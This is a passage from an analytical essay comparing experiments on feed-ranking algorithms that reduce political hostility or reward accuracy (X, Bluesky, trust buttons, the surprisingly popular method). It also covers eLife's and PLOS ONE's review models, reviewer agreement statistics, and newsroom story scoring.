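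Piccardi and colleagues' results on engagement conflict with those of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Their 2024 version found no significant change in time spent or likes. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published results, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. Both experiments took place on X in the same year, yet a cleaner feed reduced time spent in one and increased it in the other, perhaps because the Jigsaw rankings also promoted constructive posts, while the earlier extension only demoted hostile ones. Until somebody tests the two methods side by side, a company can't count on a cleaner feed to increase time spent.

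### What Bluesky users thought others believed

William Brady of Northwestern University led a third experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers could therefore write a complete ranking algorithm instead of rearranging the output of one they could not see. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they randomly gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds:

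- an engagement-based feed modelled on those of the large platforms;
- a chronological feed, which served as the control;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, designed to reduce the influence of extreme users.

According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the third feed downranked frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

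According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement-based feed contained 79 per cent more moral outrage and 57 per cent more political content than the chronological feed after the election. Posts with moral, emotional or group-related content rose by 5 per cent before the election and 23 per cent after it. The diversified feed contained 6 to 7 per cent less of this content than the engagement-based feed, a much smaller difference than the gap in outrage between the engagement-based and chronological feeds.

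Brady's team studied norms, meaning what users believed others in their network thought and approved of. After the election, people with the engagement-based feed rated their network's dislike of the other party about 4.5 points higher. They also judged less accurately how acceptable others found toxic political posts. Two accounts from the same university differ on the direction of this error. In the press release, Brady says users underestimated how *inappropriate* others found such posts, whereas Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that they underestimated how *acceptable* others found them.

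The second version is probably right. It matches the independent summary, and the researchers called the result unexpected. They would have had less reason to be surprised if seeing more toxic posts had simply made people think everyone approved of them. Brady's explanation is that toxic posts often start fights, and people who see a fight conclude that their network disapproves.

The diversified feed made people more accurate about what others found acceptable, but it did not significantly change how hostile they thought the two sides were. Neither algorithm measurably changed what people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based one. Only 13.6 per cent of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. An algorithm that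 learns from engagement can therefore fill many people's feeds with posts that appeal to only a few.

### How much weight the small effects can bear

The fall in polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was tiny, at 0.027 standard deviations, and is not very certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the index runs from about −0.05 to nearly zero, and the 1.5-degree change in the thermometer gap is not significant by the usual standard when taken alone. Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for testing ten outcomes would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in reported experience meets that standard, but the fall in polarisation, with a p-value of roughly 0.02, doesn't.

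The pooled result is more credible because the researchers announced before the experiment that they would pool the rankings, and because all five estimates point towards less polarisation. But this agreement is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would give, since all the rankings share one control group. If that group became slightly more hostile by chance, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarisation.

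In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray compares the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found and says the studies may be the start of a replicable line of research. The two figures measure different things, because Piccardi and colleagues' figure covers only warmth towards the other party. But both experiments found less hostility using similar methods, so together they are better evidence than either is alone.

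Stray also argues that a platform would get larger effects if it adopted such a ranking, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place. This is a strong explanation of why the effect was small, and it partly answers the complaint that the experiment covered only desktop use. But it doesn't show that phone users would respond in the same way, and the study recruited only people who did at least 30 per cent of their social media browsing on a computer.

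He adds that less polarised people share less polarising material, and that writers and politicians would adapt to the new incentives. The experiment could not test either effect, and adaptation could also undermine the aim of reducing hostility. As Goodhart's law predicts, people can game classifier scores just as they game clicks. Once compassion and personal stories bring an audience, a party's social media team can learn to put an attack inside a sad story.

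Single interventions, such as a conversation or an advertisement, reduce the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect fades. Stray also argues that a new ranking keeps working for as long as the platform uses it. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than its "six months" suggest, because that period includes at least two weeks of unaltered feeds and the weeks after the last survey. By that survey, in mid-January, the Jigsaw rankings had been running for about four months, and the other three for just over three months on X and Reddit and about twelve weeks on Facebook. The researchers estimate that users take around three months to adjust to a change. The results are therefore good evidence that the effect outlasts the initial novelty, but no evidence for Stray's suggestion that it might compound.

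Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Similar proportions dropped out of every group, so the dropouts probably didn't create a false difference between the rankings and the control. But they do make the sample less typical, since the people who remained were willing to keep the extension in their browser for small payments.

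The sample also leaned Democratic (62 per cent). This seems not to have mattered much for polarisation, because the estimated effect was about the same for Democrats as for everyone else. The effect on news knowledge did differ, with participants who weren't Democrats scoring 0.15 standard deviations lower on the quiz than similar people in the control group. This difference isn't visible in the overall average. It could be due to chance, given the many subgroup comparisons, but a platform should check it before adopting any of the rankings.

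The effect of the changed feeds may depend more on whether people use X than on their party. Among participants who had not visited X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the estimated fall in polarisation was 0.015 and not significant. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, a commentary in *Science* on the earlier experiment, warns that changes to a platform can make old findings obsolete. X has replaced its ranking system since 2024, so the results for X are the most likely to be out of date.

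### Software that judges constructive speech

All three experiments depend on software that decides which posts are hostile or constructive. Jigsaw's classifiers learned from human ratings of 11,973 comments. On test data, the respect classifier scores a comment that people rated respectful above one they did not 96 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for the reasoning classifier is 87 per cent. These tests show that the software reproduces the raters' judgement, but not that their judgement suits every community.

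Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length, and removed those for profanity and flirtation because they flagged too many constructive comments. They did not systematically validate the language model that Diverse Approval used to predict which posts both parties would like. That ranking had the weakest estimated effect on polarisation, and it is unclear whether the idea failed or the model's predictions were inaccurate. Asking a sample of Republicans and Democrats to rate the inserted posts would help settle this.

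Even an accurate classifier has a political effect. A formula that subtracts points for moral outrage will push down posts exposing real corruption along with false accusations of corruption. Some Facebook employees raised the same objection to penalising the angry reaction.

Brady tries to avoid the difficulty by saying that his team makes no "top-down decision about content itself" and only reduces the influence of extreme users. That doesn't match the university's account, which says the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, so some of the fall in toxicity was built into the design. Testing a version that limited only the most prolific accounts would show how much of the benefit a platform could get without judging what people say.

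### Should a platform try to change attitudes?

Some people will object to the aim itself. A company that ranks posts to make citizens like their opponents more is trying to influence their politics, even if it favours neither party. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the aim raises serious ethical and political questions. They answer that they want to make conflict less destructive, not to end it or enforce consensus. They can also point out that engagement-based ranking already affects how people see their opponents, as the Bluesky experiment found, so keeping the present system is not neutral.

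This second reply is persuasive against anyone who thinks platforms influence attitudes only intentionally, but it doesn't settle who should choose the direction of that influence. Piccardi and colleagues made people colder towards their opponents about as easily as they made others warmer, and a company or government with worse intentions could use the same tool. Public rules and outside audits would make misuse easier to detect.

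Researchers also disagree about how much good it does to reduce political hostility. Stray and colleagues argue that affective polarisation weakens democratic norms and can lead to violence, but they acknowledge research that finds little evidence for either link. Their own participants became slightly less hostile but no less supportive of political violence. Participants' general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. A platform could reasonably value that increase for its own sake, but it shouldn't advertise the ranking as a way to prevent violence.

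Several of the researchers favor letting users choose how their feeds are ranked. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern University that she hopes people will learn how algorithms influence them and gain some control over their feeds. In an article reprinted by Brewminate, that experiment's researchers describe growing interest in letting people choose the principles that shape what they see. Members of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people on Bluesky and related apps use or create feeds of this kind.

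If users choose such a feed and its designers explain what it promotes, most of the objection about manipulation no longer applies. But the benefit may also be smaller, because the people who ask for a less hostile feed are probably not the ones who most enjoy the fights. To reach everyone else, the platform would have to make the feed the default, and it would again be deciding for people who never asked.

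## Experiments that rank or reward posts for accuracy

A courteous post can be false, so making a feed less hostile does not necessarily make it more accurate. Software that ranks posts by accuracy needs some evidence of which ones are right, usually before anyone has checked them. Knowledge-Based Trust used the claims of other websites, and Community Notes uses agreement between raters who usually disagree. Other researchers have tried evidence that is easier to collect, such as which posts people pass over, what they expect others to answer, and whom they trust.

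### Feeds chosen to make a group more accurate

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen built a miniature social network for *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024). They recruited 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, and showed them 72 short posts paraphrased from real ones. The posts covered six claims, with six posts supporting each claim and six opposing it. Participants could upvote a post, downvote it, or pass if they were unsure or indifferent.

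Three of the claims were forecasts about July 2023: that the S&P 500 share index would end the month lower than it had been six months earlier, that the month would be the hottest July on record, and that President Biden's approval rating would be above 44 per cent at the end of the month. Nobody knew the answers during the experiment. The other three concerned religion, gender-neutral bathrooms and whether platforms should ever remove content, and had no correct answer.

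Another 1,000 people then rated their belief in each claim from 0 to 100, read a feed of three posts about it, and rated their belief again. Burton and colleagues randomly gave each person one of five kinds of feed. One kind contained random posts, and the others used the votes from the first stage:

- "total engagement" chose the posts with the most upvotes and downvotes combined;
- "in-group engagement" chose those with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side;
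- "bridging" chose those with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes;
- "intelligence" chose those with the highest sum of upvotes from the other side and passes from the reader's own.

The last score is meant to find posts that will make the group's beliefs more accurate, though it contains no estimate of whether a post is true. If opponents value a post and the reader's own side shrugs at it, it may contain an inconvenient fact that the reader's side has neglected. Here is how the four scores would work for a liberal reader, with invented votes from 100 liberals and 100 conservatives:

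| Post | Liberals: up, down, pass | Conservatives: up, down, pass | Total engagement | In-group upvotes | Conservative upvotes per liberal upvote | "Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 10, 20 | 15, 65, 20 | 160 | **70** | 0.21 | 35 |
| B | 40, 20, 40 | 38, 22, 40 | 120 | 40 | **0.95** | 78 |
| C | 15, 30, 55 | 60, 10, 30 | 115 | 15 | 4.00 | **115** |
| D | 45, 50, 5 | 20, 75, 5 | **190** | 45 | 0.44 | 25 |

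Each score ranks a different post first. Post C has the highest "intelligence" score because 60 conservatives upvoted it and 55 liberals passed. It might contain a neglected fact, or it might be a dull post that conservatives happen to agree with.

For the forecasts, the researchers measured error in two ways. The group's error is (T − average belief)², where T is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The individual error is the average of (T − belief)² over all members. A group can therefore be accurate even though its members disagree. The researchers drew 10,000 random groups of 100 people from each condition and calculated how often a group with one feed improved more than a group with another. A result of 50 per cent would mean that the two feeds tied.

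| "Intelligence" feed compared with | Group accuracy improved more | Individual accuracy improved more |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 67% | 80% |
| In-group engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Total engagement | 17% | 25% |

The "intelligence" feed did better on accuracy than three of the other feeds but much worse than the plain engagement feed. An article from the University of Copenhagen quotes Burton as saying that it improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking", but in these figures it did better than only one of the two engagement feeds. The abstract of the version presented at the CHI conference, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), reports only "partial support" for the idea.

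Bridging did no better at its own task of bringing people closer together on the questions of value. It beat the in-group feed 65 per cent of the time but random posts only 35 per cent of the time. This may be because the ratio ignores how many people liked a post. A post with two upvotes from each side counts as perfectly balanced, whereas a Community Note needs actual approval from both.

The in-group feed produced the least accurate beliefs and the least consensus, yet readers rated its posts the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes. The first stage of the experiment suggests that this happened because people favoured posts they agreed with. They had a 57 per cent chance of upvoting a post that matched their existing beliefs and a 24 per cent chance of upvoting one that didn't. A feed built from liberals' upvotes therefore mostly shows liberals good arguments for what they already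 think. They enjoy the arguments and become more confident, even on questions where they were wrong. This is a problem for platforms that hope to use surveys to correct for engagement, because in this experiment a survey about insight would have chosen the same feed as the upvotes.

Readers rated the total-engagement feed the least civil and most emotional of the five, but it left them with the most accurate forecasts. Perhaps posts that provoke votes from everyone expose people to more of the opposing case. The result could also be luck, because there were only three forecasts and two of the events didn't happen, which gave an advantage to any feed that merely made people more doubtful. For example, if a feed lowers a group's average belief in an event from 55 to 45, the group's squared error falls from 3,025 to 2,025 if the event doesn't happen and rises by the same amount if it does.

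The 10,000 groups don't remove this problem, because they all draw on the same 200 or so people per feed and the same three outcomes. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, with which all three researchers are affiliated, acknowledges that the effects varied greatly by topic. The experiment is good evidence that a three-post feed can shift people's beliefs immediately, but it doesn't provide strong evidence about which ranking makes those beliefs most accurate. Repeating it with a few hundred forecasts would help more than recruiting more readers.

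### Answers that beat expectations

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because they know it as a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, but the people who know this are outvoted. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, because both groups are about equally confident.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking people to answer a yes-or-no question and predict what percentage of others will say yes. Their method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

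A hypothetical example shows why this might work. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, 60 per cent of people would say yes if it were not, and 90 per cent would if it were. People know both percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital. They start out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and treat their own hunch as evidence.

- A yes voter puts the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent will say yes.
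- A no voter puts it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and predicts 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 per cent.

Since 60 per cent vote yes, the average prediction for the yes vote is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66 = 73.2 per cent. "No" therefore gets 40 per cent against a prediction of 26.8, so the method correctly chooses "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, 90 per cent would vote yes against an average prediction of 76.8, and the method would choose "yes". Every prediction for the yes vote falls between 60 and 90 per cent, while the actual vote is either 60 or 90.

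Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split.

In the art experiment, the surprisingly popular method corrected the majority vote's tendency to price expensive works too low. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The professionals guessed low because they knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 to about 25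 per cent.

The mathematical guarantee assumes a large crowd whose members together have enough evidence to settle the question. It also assumes that their private evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, which is doubtful where everyone reads the same viral post, and that they know roughly how people would vote if each answer were true. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. Aurelien Baillon, an economist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, told MIT that if people have no idea what others think and guess 50 per cent, the method just returns the majority's answer.

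The method does worse when people misjudge what others believe. Suppose 15 per cent of voters believe the false rumour that the city has banned bicycles. The other 85 per cent think it so silly that they expect only 5 per cent to believe it, while the believers expect 20 per cent. The average prediction is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 20 = 7.25 per cent. The rumour has about twice as many believers as predicted, so the method declares it true, although a majority vote would have rejected it. The same could happen with any conspiracy theory whose following most people underestimate. The Bluesky experiment, in which ranking distorted people's ideas of what others found acceptable, suggests that such misjudgements are common where platforms would want to use the method.

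Forecasts are a harder test of the method than questions about state capitals. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, applied it to football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections. It gave the most accurate collective predictions only when the forecasters knew the subject well. A feed also has to put posts in order. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to ranking several alternatives by asking people to predict either which one others will put first or how others will rank them all. Both versions require every voter to answer an extra question, which is a lot to ask of someone scrolling through a feed.

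### Buttons for trust

Likes reward people for sharing posts that others enjoy, whether or not the posts are true. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (2023), Globig, Holtz and colleagues tested whether "trust" and "distrust" buttons would reward accuracy instead. They ran three experiments and repeated each with new participants, for a total of 951 people.

In the first experiment, 106 Democrats and Republicans reacted to 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true. The researchers measured each button's discernment, or how well it separated true posts from false ones. For "trust" and "like", discernment is the percentage of true posts that got the reaction minus the percentage of false posts that did. For "distrust" and "dislike", the subtraction is reversed. "Distrust" scored 15.6 points and "trust" 9.9, compared with 6.0 for "like" and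 3.4 for "dislike". People also used the trust buttons more often. A trust count is therefore a better sign of accuracy than a like count, but still a poor one, because all four scores are low.

In the second experiment, 288 new participants decided whether to share or skip each of the same posts. After sharing a post, they saw how many people had trusted, distrusted, liked or disliked it, depending on their group, while a control group saw nothing. Participants believed the reactions were live, but Globig and colleagues had taken them from the first experiment. The third experiment, with 391 people, showed positive and negative counts together. It used only 40 posts, chosen because Republicans and Democrats had pressed "trust" on them at similar rates.

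The researchers report how much people shared and how discerning they were. Because half the posts were false, these two averages imply roughly how many true and false posts each group shared:

| Feedback | All posts shared | Discernment | True posts shared | False posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Second experiment* | | | | |
| None | 27.7% | 8.4 points | 32% | 24% |
| Likes | 33.3% | 8.1 points | 37% | 29% |
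| Trusts | 30.4% | 17.6 points | 39% | 22% |
| *Third experiment* | | | | |
| None | 25.9% | 0.8 points | 26% | 25% |
| Likes and dislikes | 30.4% | 4.2 points | 33% | 28% |
| Trusts and distrusts | 36.2% | 10.1 points | 41% | 31% |

Trust feedback roughly doubled discernment compared with likes in both experiments. Globig and colleagues conclude that it reduced the sharing of misinformation without reducing engagement. The second experiment supports this, at least in comparison with likes. In the third, people who saw trusts and distrusts shared a higher proportion of true posts, but they shared so many more posts overall that the number of false ones also rose. Whether that result is an improvement depends on whether a platform wants to lower the proportion of falsehoods in its feeds or the number of people who see any falsehood.

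The buttons had less effect on what people believed. At the end of the second experiment, participants rated each post's accuracy from 0 to 100. The average error was 47.2 points with trust or distrust feedback and 50.6 with likes or dislikes. Someone who answered 50 every time would have an error of 50, so neither group had learned much. The third experiment found no effect of feedback on beliefs, but repeats of both experiments did find one.

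The replayed reactions came from strangers who had nothing to gain. On a real platform, most reactions come from an author's followers, who may press "trust" to show loyalty, just as Reddit's users down-vote comments they disagree with. Once trust counts bring an audience, authors will also have a reason to ask followers to press the button. A trial on a live network could test whether users still press "trust" more often on true posts than on false ones after six months.

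### Rating the outlet instead of the post

A platform can judge publishers instead of every post, since there are far fewer publishers. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked two groups of Americans (1,010 and 970) how familiar they were with 60 news sources and how much they trusted them. The sources were mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites that give slanted accounts of real events, and sites that publish invented stories.

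Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren't great at judging news sources* (2019) reports that crowds, unlike individuals, do almost as well as professional fact-checkers. When Pennycook and Rand gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's average ratings correlated with the professionals' at 0.90. The parties differed over some mainstream outlets, but an article quoted by Price (2019) reports that both had a similarly low opinion of little-known sites that publish falsehoods and of hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos.

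The correlation of 0.90 is high partly because the 60 sources included both famous newspapers and sites that fabricate stories. Telling these apart is enough to produce a high correlation, even if people can't say which of two respectable newspapers is more careful. The ratings would therefore be more useful for moving the worst sites down a feed than for ranking the rest.

The crowd also became much less reliable when the researchers dropped ratings from people who didn't know the source. Suppose a site invents stories, and 90 of 100 raters have never heard of it and give it 1.5 out of 5, while ten regular readers give it 4. The average is 1.75, but it rises to 4 if only the people who know the site are counted. Not having heard of a site was useful evidence in this study because most reliable outlets were well known. But an honest local paper that started last month would get the same 1.75.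 A platform that ranked by these ratings would protect established publishers from new ones, and would need another way for good newcomers to rise.

Ratings may do more good when they are used to rank posts than when they are shown to readers. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) added labels showing the credibility of news sources to people's social feeds and search results. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. Correcting a specific claim seems to have more effect than labels like these. In *Trust the crowd*, an experiment by Phan Vu and Saling (2026), fact-checks by crowds and by experts both made people less confident in false posts. But the experiment had only 102 participants, so it could easily have missed a difference between the two kinds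 of fact-check.

### Opinions, delays and campaigns

All four approaches work best on claims that somebody can eventually settle, and many posts don't make one. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* started with 796 links from Facebook, from a sample weighted towards popular articles, political and health topics, and material that Facebook's models rated as likely to be false. The researchers had to discard 299 of them (38 per cent) because the headline and opening lines contained no claim of fact. A platform can't score such articles for accuracy, so it would need a second objective for them and someone to decide which articles it applied to. Writers could then escape the accuracy score by rewriting a doubtful claim as an opinion or a question.

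Contested factual claims pose another problem. PolitiFact supplied the correct answers for the trust buttons, and professional fact-checkers supplied the standard for the ratings of news sources, so neither study can show that a crowd would be right where the professionals are wrong or divided. The third trust experiment also left out the posts on which the parties' trust differed most, which are the hardest for platforms to handle. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence" instead of what is true. That is an honest way to put the question, but the best-supported answer will still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

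Even a claim with a clear answer may take too long to check. Burton and colleagues had to wait until after July to find out which beliefs were accurate, and by then users of a real feed would have moved on to other subjects. LessWrong's annual review is slow for the same reason. A site could still use late answers to decide whose judgement to trust next time, for example by giving more weight to people who upvoted sound forecasts. But nobody has shown that a good record on share prices carries over to health or war.

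The participants in these experiments also had no particular reason to cheat. Suppose 1,000 honest people vote in the Philadelphia example, and campaigners join them, all voting "yes" and predicting that nobody else will. Just 133 campaigners would be enough to make the wrong answer surprisingly popular, because the 733 yes votes would exceed the 732 implied by the average prediction. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people by a formula that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions, but a small payment won't deter someone who wants a lie to spread. The "intelligence" score is even easier to manipulate, since conservatives can push a post towards liberal readers by upvoting it, and fake liberal accounts can help by passing.

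Polling a random sample of users, instead of counting whoever turns up, would keep out most campaigners. A group of 133 on a site with a million users would have little chance of getting even one member onto a panel of 1,000. But a random panel would also contain few specialists, and evidence from Rutchick and colleagues suggests that the surprisingly popular method needs people who know the subject.

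## Journals, newsrooms and a chat channel: significance and novelty

Scientific journals already rely on specialists, who usually have to judge both whether a paper's conclusions are sound and whether they matter enough for the journal. Readers see only that the journal published the paper. PLOS ONE and eLife have tried to separate the two judgments.

### Importance left to readers

PLOS ONE, an open-access journal launched in 2006, publishes whatever its reviewers find technically sound. Its *Journal Information* lists validity, methods and ethics as the criteria, "not perceived significance". In a guide, the journal tells editors to ignore novelty and welcome replications and studies that found no effect. It argued in an earlier version of the policy that editors' guesses about impact can delay work that later proves highly significant, and that readers should judge importance after publication.

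The Scholarly Kitchen (2010), a blog about academic publishing, objected mainly to the way PLOS ONE used this policy to disparage other journals. In its headline, the blog asked whether a paper could be sound and still report nothing meaningful. It can, since a careful measurement of something nobody needs to know would pass review. Readers then have to find the important papers themselves, and citation counts are the easiest signal to use. In *The Assessment of Science* (2013), Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki estimate that chance explains at least 1.5 times as much of the variation in citations as merit does.

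### eLife's two scales

In 2023 the biology journal eLife stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review. It now publishes every paper its editors send to reviewers, with the reviews and a short assessment. The assessors use one fixed set of words to describe the significance of the findings and another to describe the strength of the evidence.

*An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary* (Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues, 2024) examines how readers understand these words. For the paper, 301 people, nearly all with doctorates, rated imaginary studies from 0 to 100. The last column shows the median rating for each word.

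| Word | Meaning | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| *Significance* | | |
| Landmark | Profound implications, likely to have widespread influence | 94 |
| Fundamental | Substantially advances understanding of major questions | 83 |
| Important | Implications beyond a single subfield | 72 |
| Valuable | Implications for a subfield | 70 |
| Useful | Focused importance and scope | 60 |
| *Evidence* | | |
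| Exceptional | Sets new standards for a field | 95 |
| Compelling | More rigorous than the current state of the art | 80 |
| Convincing | Appropriate methods, in line with the state of the art | 75 |
| Solid | Broadly supports the claims, with minor weaknesses | 74 |
| Incomplete | Only partially supports the main claims | 20 |
| Inadequate | Does not support the main claims | 10 |

eLife's two scales let it describe a paper that a single verdict would misrepresent. In one of its sample assessments, a new way in which cells move would be a "fundamental" discovery if confirmed, but the functional analyses are "inadequate". A traditional journal would have to accept or reject that paper.

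The words themselves work less well. Only 20 per cent of participants put the significance words in the intended order, and only 15 per cent did so with the evidence words. With plainer phrases such as "high importance" and "moderate importance", the figures rose to 62 and 67 per cent. "Important" and "valuable" are only two points apart, yet Adamson's *The eLife Model* found that they describe four-fifths of the 2,051 finished articles it analysed. So for most eLife papers, a reader who hasn't seen the scale learns very little from the significance word. Hardwicke and colleagues suggest showing readers the order of the words, which would be easy to do and would help.

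Adamson also compared the first and final versions of these articles. The evidence rating improved in 44 per cent of cases and the significance rating in 20 per cent. Authors can run another experiment when reviewers find the evidence weak, but they can't do much to make a minor question more significant.

eLife hasn't removed editors' judgement altogether. According to *How and why eLife selects papers for peer review*, editors consider whether they can find good reviewers and whether the reviews will be valuable to other scientists. In 2025 they sent out 35 per cent of submissions, so about two-thirds of papers still met with a rejection of the old kind, before anyone had rated them.

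### What the new model cost eLife

A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. Authors value it because universities in many countries use it to judge the people who publish there. Clarivate, the company that calculates it, stopped indexing new eLife papers in October 2024. Retraction Watch's *eLife won't get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024) reports that the company cited a policy on journals in which publication is "decoupled from validation by peer review".

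eLife offered Clarivate only the papers with evidence rated "solid" or better, about 93 per cent of the total. That kept most papers in the index but made the journal ineligible for an impact factor. Its last one was 6.4, according to HKUST Library's *Changes to eLife's Indexing Status*.

Authors reacted much more strongly to eLife's loss of its impact factor than to its new model. eLife received about 508 submissions a month in 2023 after the model began, 533 a month in 2024 and 238 a month in 2025, according to annual totals in an update by Rodgers and Pattinson, two eLife executives. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions fell by 18 per cent in the United Kingdom, 40 per cent in the United States and about 80 per cent in China. Researchers in the countries with the steepest falls may have thought as well of eLife as before, but many probably couldn't publish there without hurting their careers.

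Rodgers and Pattinson argue that eLife mostly lost weaker papers. They infer this from the higher proportion of submissions that editors now send to reviewers. That proportion might also have risen because editors with fewer papers to choose from became less strict. The journal's significance ratings have stayed about the same, which is evidence against that explanation, though eLife's own reviewers and editors assign them. eLife's *Scientific Publishing* adds that other journals suffered larger falls when they lost their impact factors. Most of those journals had lost them for misconduct such as mass self-citation, so the comparison makes eLife look better than it should.

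According to HKUST Library, Clarivate argues that untrustworthy papers could benefit from being in the index. Timothy Behrens, eLife's editor-in-chief, told FQxI's *Rethinking Gatekeeping in Science* that all science is incomplete, and that Clarivate is wrong to treat "incomplete" as damning. Behrens has the better argument when people read the assessment, because every journal publishes some weak papers and few label them. But a hiring committee that only counts indexed papers never sees the label, and Clarivate's customers include many such committees.

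### Do experts agree on what matters?

Both eLife's words and an ordinary journal's verdict rely on experts being able to recognise important work. *Looking for Landmarks* (Allen, Jones and colleagues, 2009) tested this ability on new biomedical papers linked to the Wellcome Trust, a research funder. Sixteen experts were split into pairs, and the two members of each pair independently rated the same papers as "for the record", "useful step forward", "major addition to knowledge" or "landmark".

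For 96 per cent of the 716 papers with two ratings, the ratings matched or were one category apart. This sounds impressive, but four-fifths of all ratings were in the bottom two categories. Two reviewers handing out the same mix of ratings at random would have come that close 88 per cent of the time. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki, who reanalysed the data, found that the reviewers gave exactly the same rating 47 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent expected by chance. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the reviewers achieved:

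kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.47 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.12

Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1. Allen and colleagues got 0.13 with a version that gives partial credit for near misses. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) reports an average kappa of 0.17, calculated from earlier studies of journal reviews in general.

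Reviewers agreed more about the top-rated papers. Of the 24 papers that at least one reviewer called landmarks, six got that rating from both reviewers, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. However, the reviewers could see where each paper had appeared, and all six were in *Science* or *Nature*. Reviewers' ratings correlated more strongly with the journal's impact factor (0.48) than with each other (0.36). When Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki controlled for the impact factor, the correlation between reviewers fell to 0.15. Good journals may choose better papers, but in a second set of papers, those in high-impact journals got better ratings than others with similar numbers of citations.

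NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, tested the consistency of its acceptance decisions in 2014 and again in 2021 by giving about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Since NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, a committee choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of the papers that the other accepted. The committees judged both soundness and importance, so the results don't show which of the two caused the disagreement.

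Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki call the disagreement between reviewers "error". In a reply, *Expert Failure* (2013), Eisen, MacCallum and Neylon doubt that any single objective measure of merit exists. Research on grants supports them. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) summarises evidence that reviewers disagree largely because they weigh originality, feasibility and likely impact differently, even under shared guidelines. If one reviewer values a surprising result and another a useful one, averaging their scores hides that difference, which a reader would want to know about. eLife could publish each reviewer's rating beside the agreed word, so that readers could see whether all the reviewers found a paper "important" or were divided.

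Some of the disagreement also arises because reviewers have to judge work so early. LessWrong holds its annual review after members have had time to see what became of a post, but a journal can't wait a year to decide what to publish.

### News values in a formula

News editors have even less time. In 2015 staff at *Svenska Dagbladet*, a Stockholm newspaper owned by Schibsted, met to rate imaginary stories from 1 to 5. A 4 per cent fall in the stock market got 3.5, a prime minister's proposal for more security cameras 4.0 and a Strindberg premiere 2.5, according to Karén, then the paper's editor-in-chief. Journalists now give each story a similar rating and a short, medium or long lifetime (Columbia Journalism Review describes both settings), and software uses these to order the front page.

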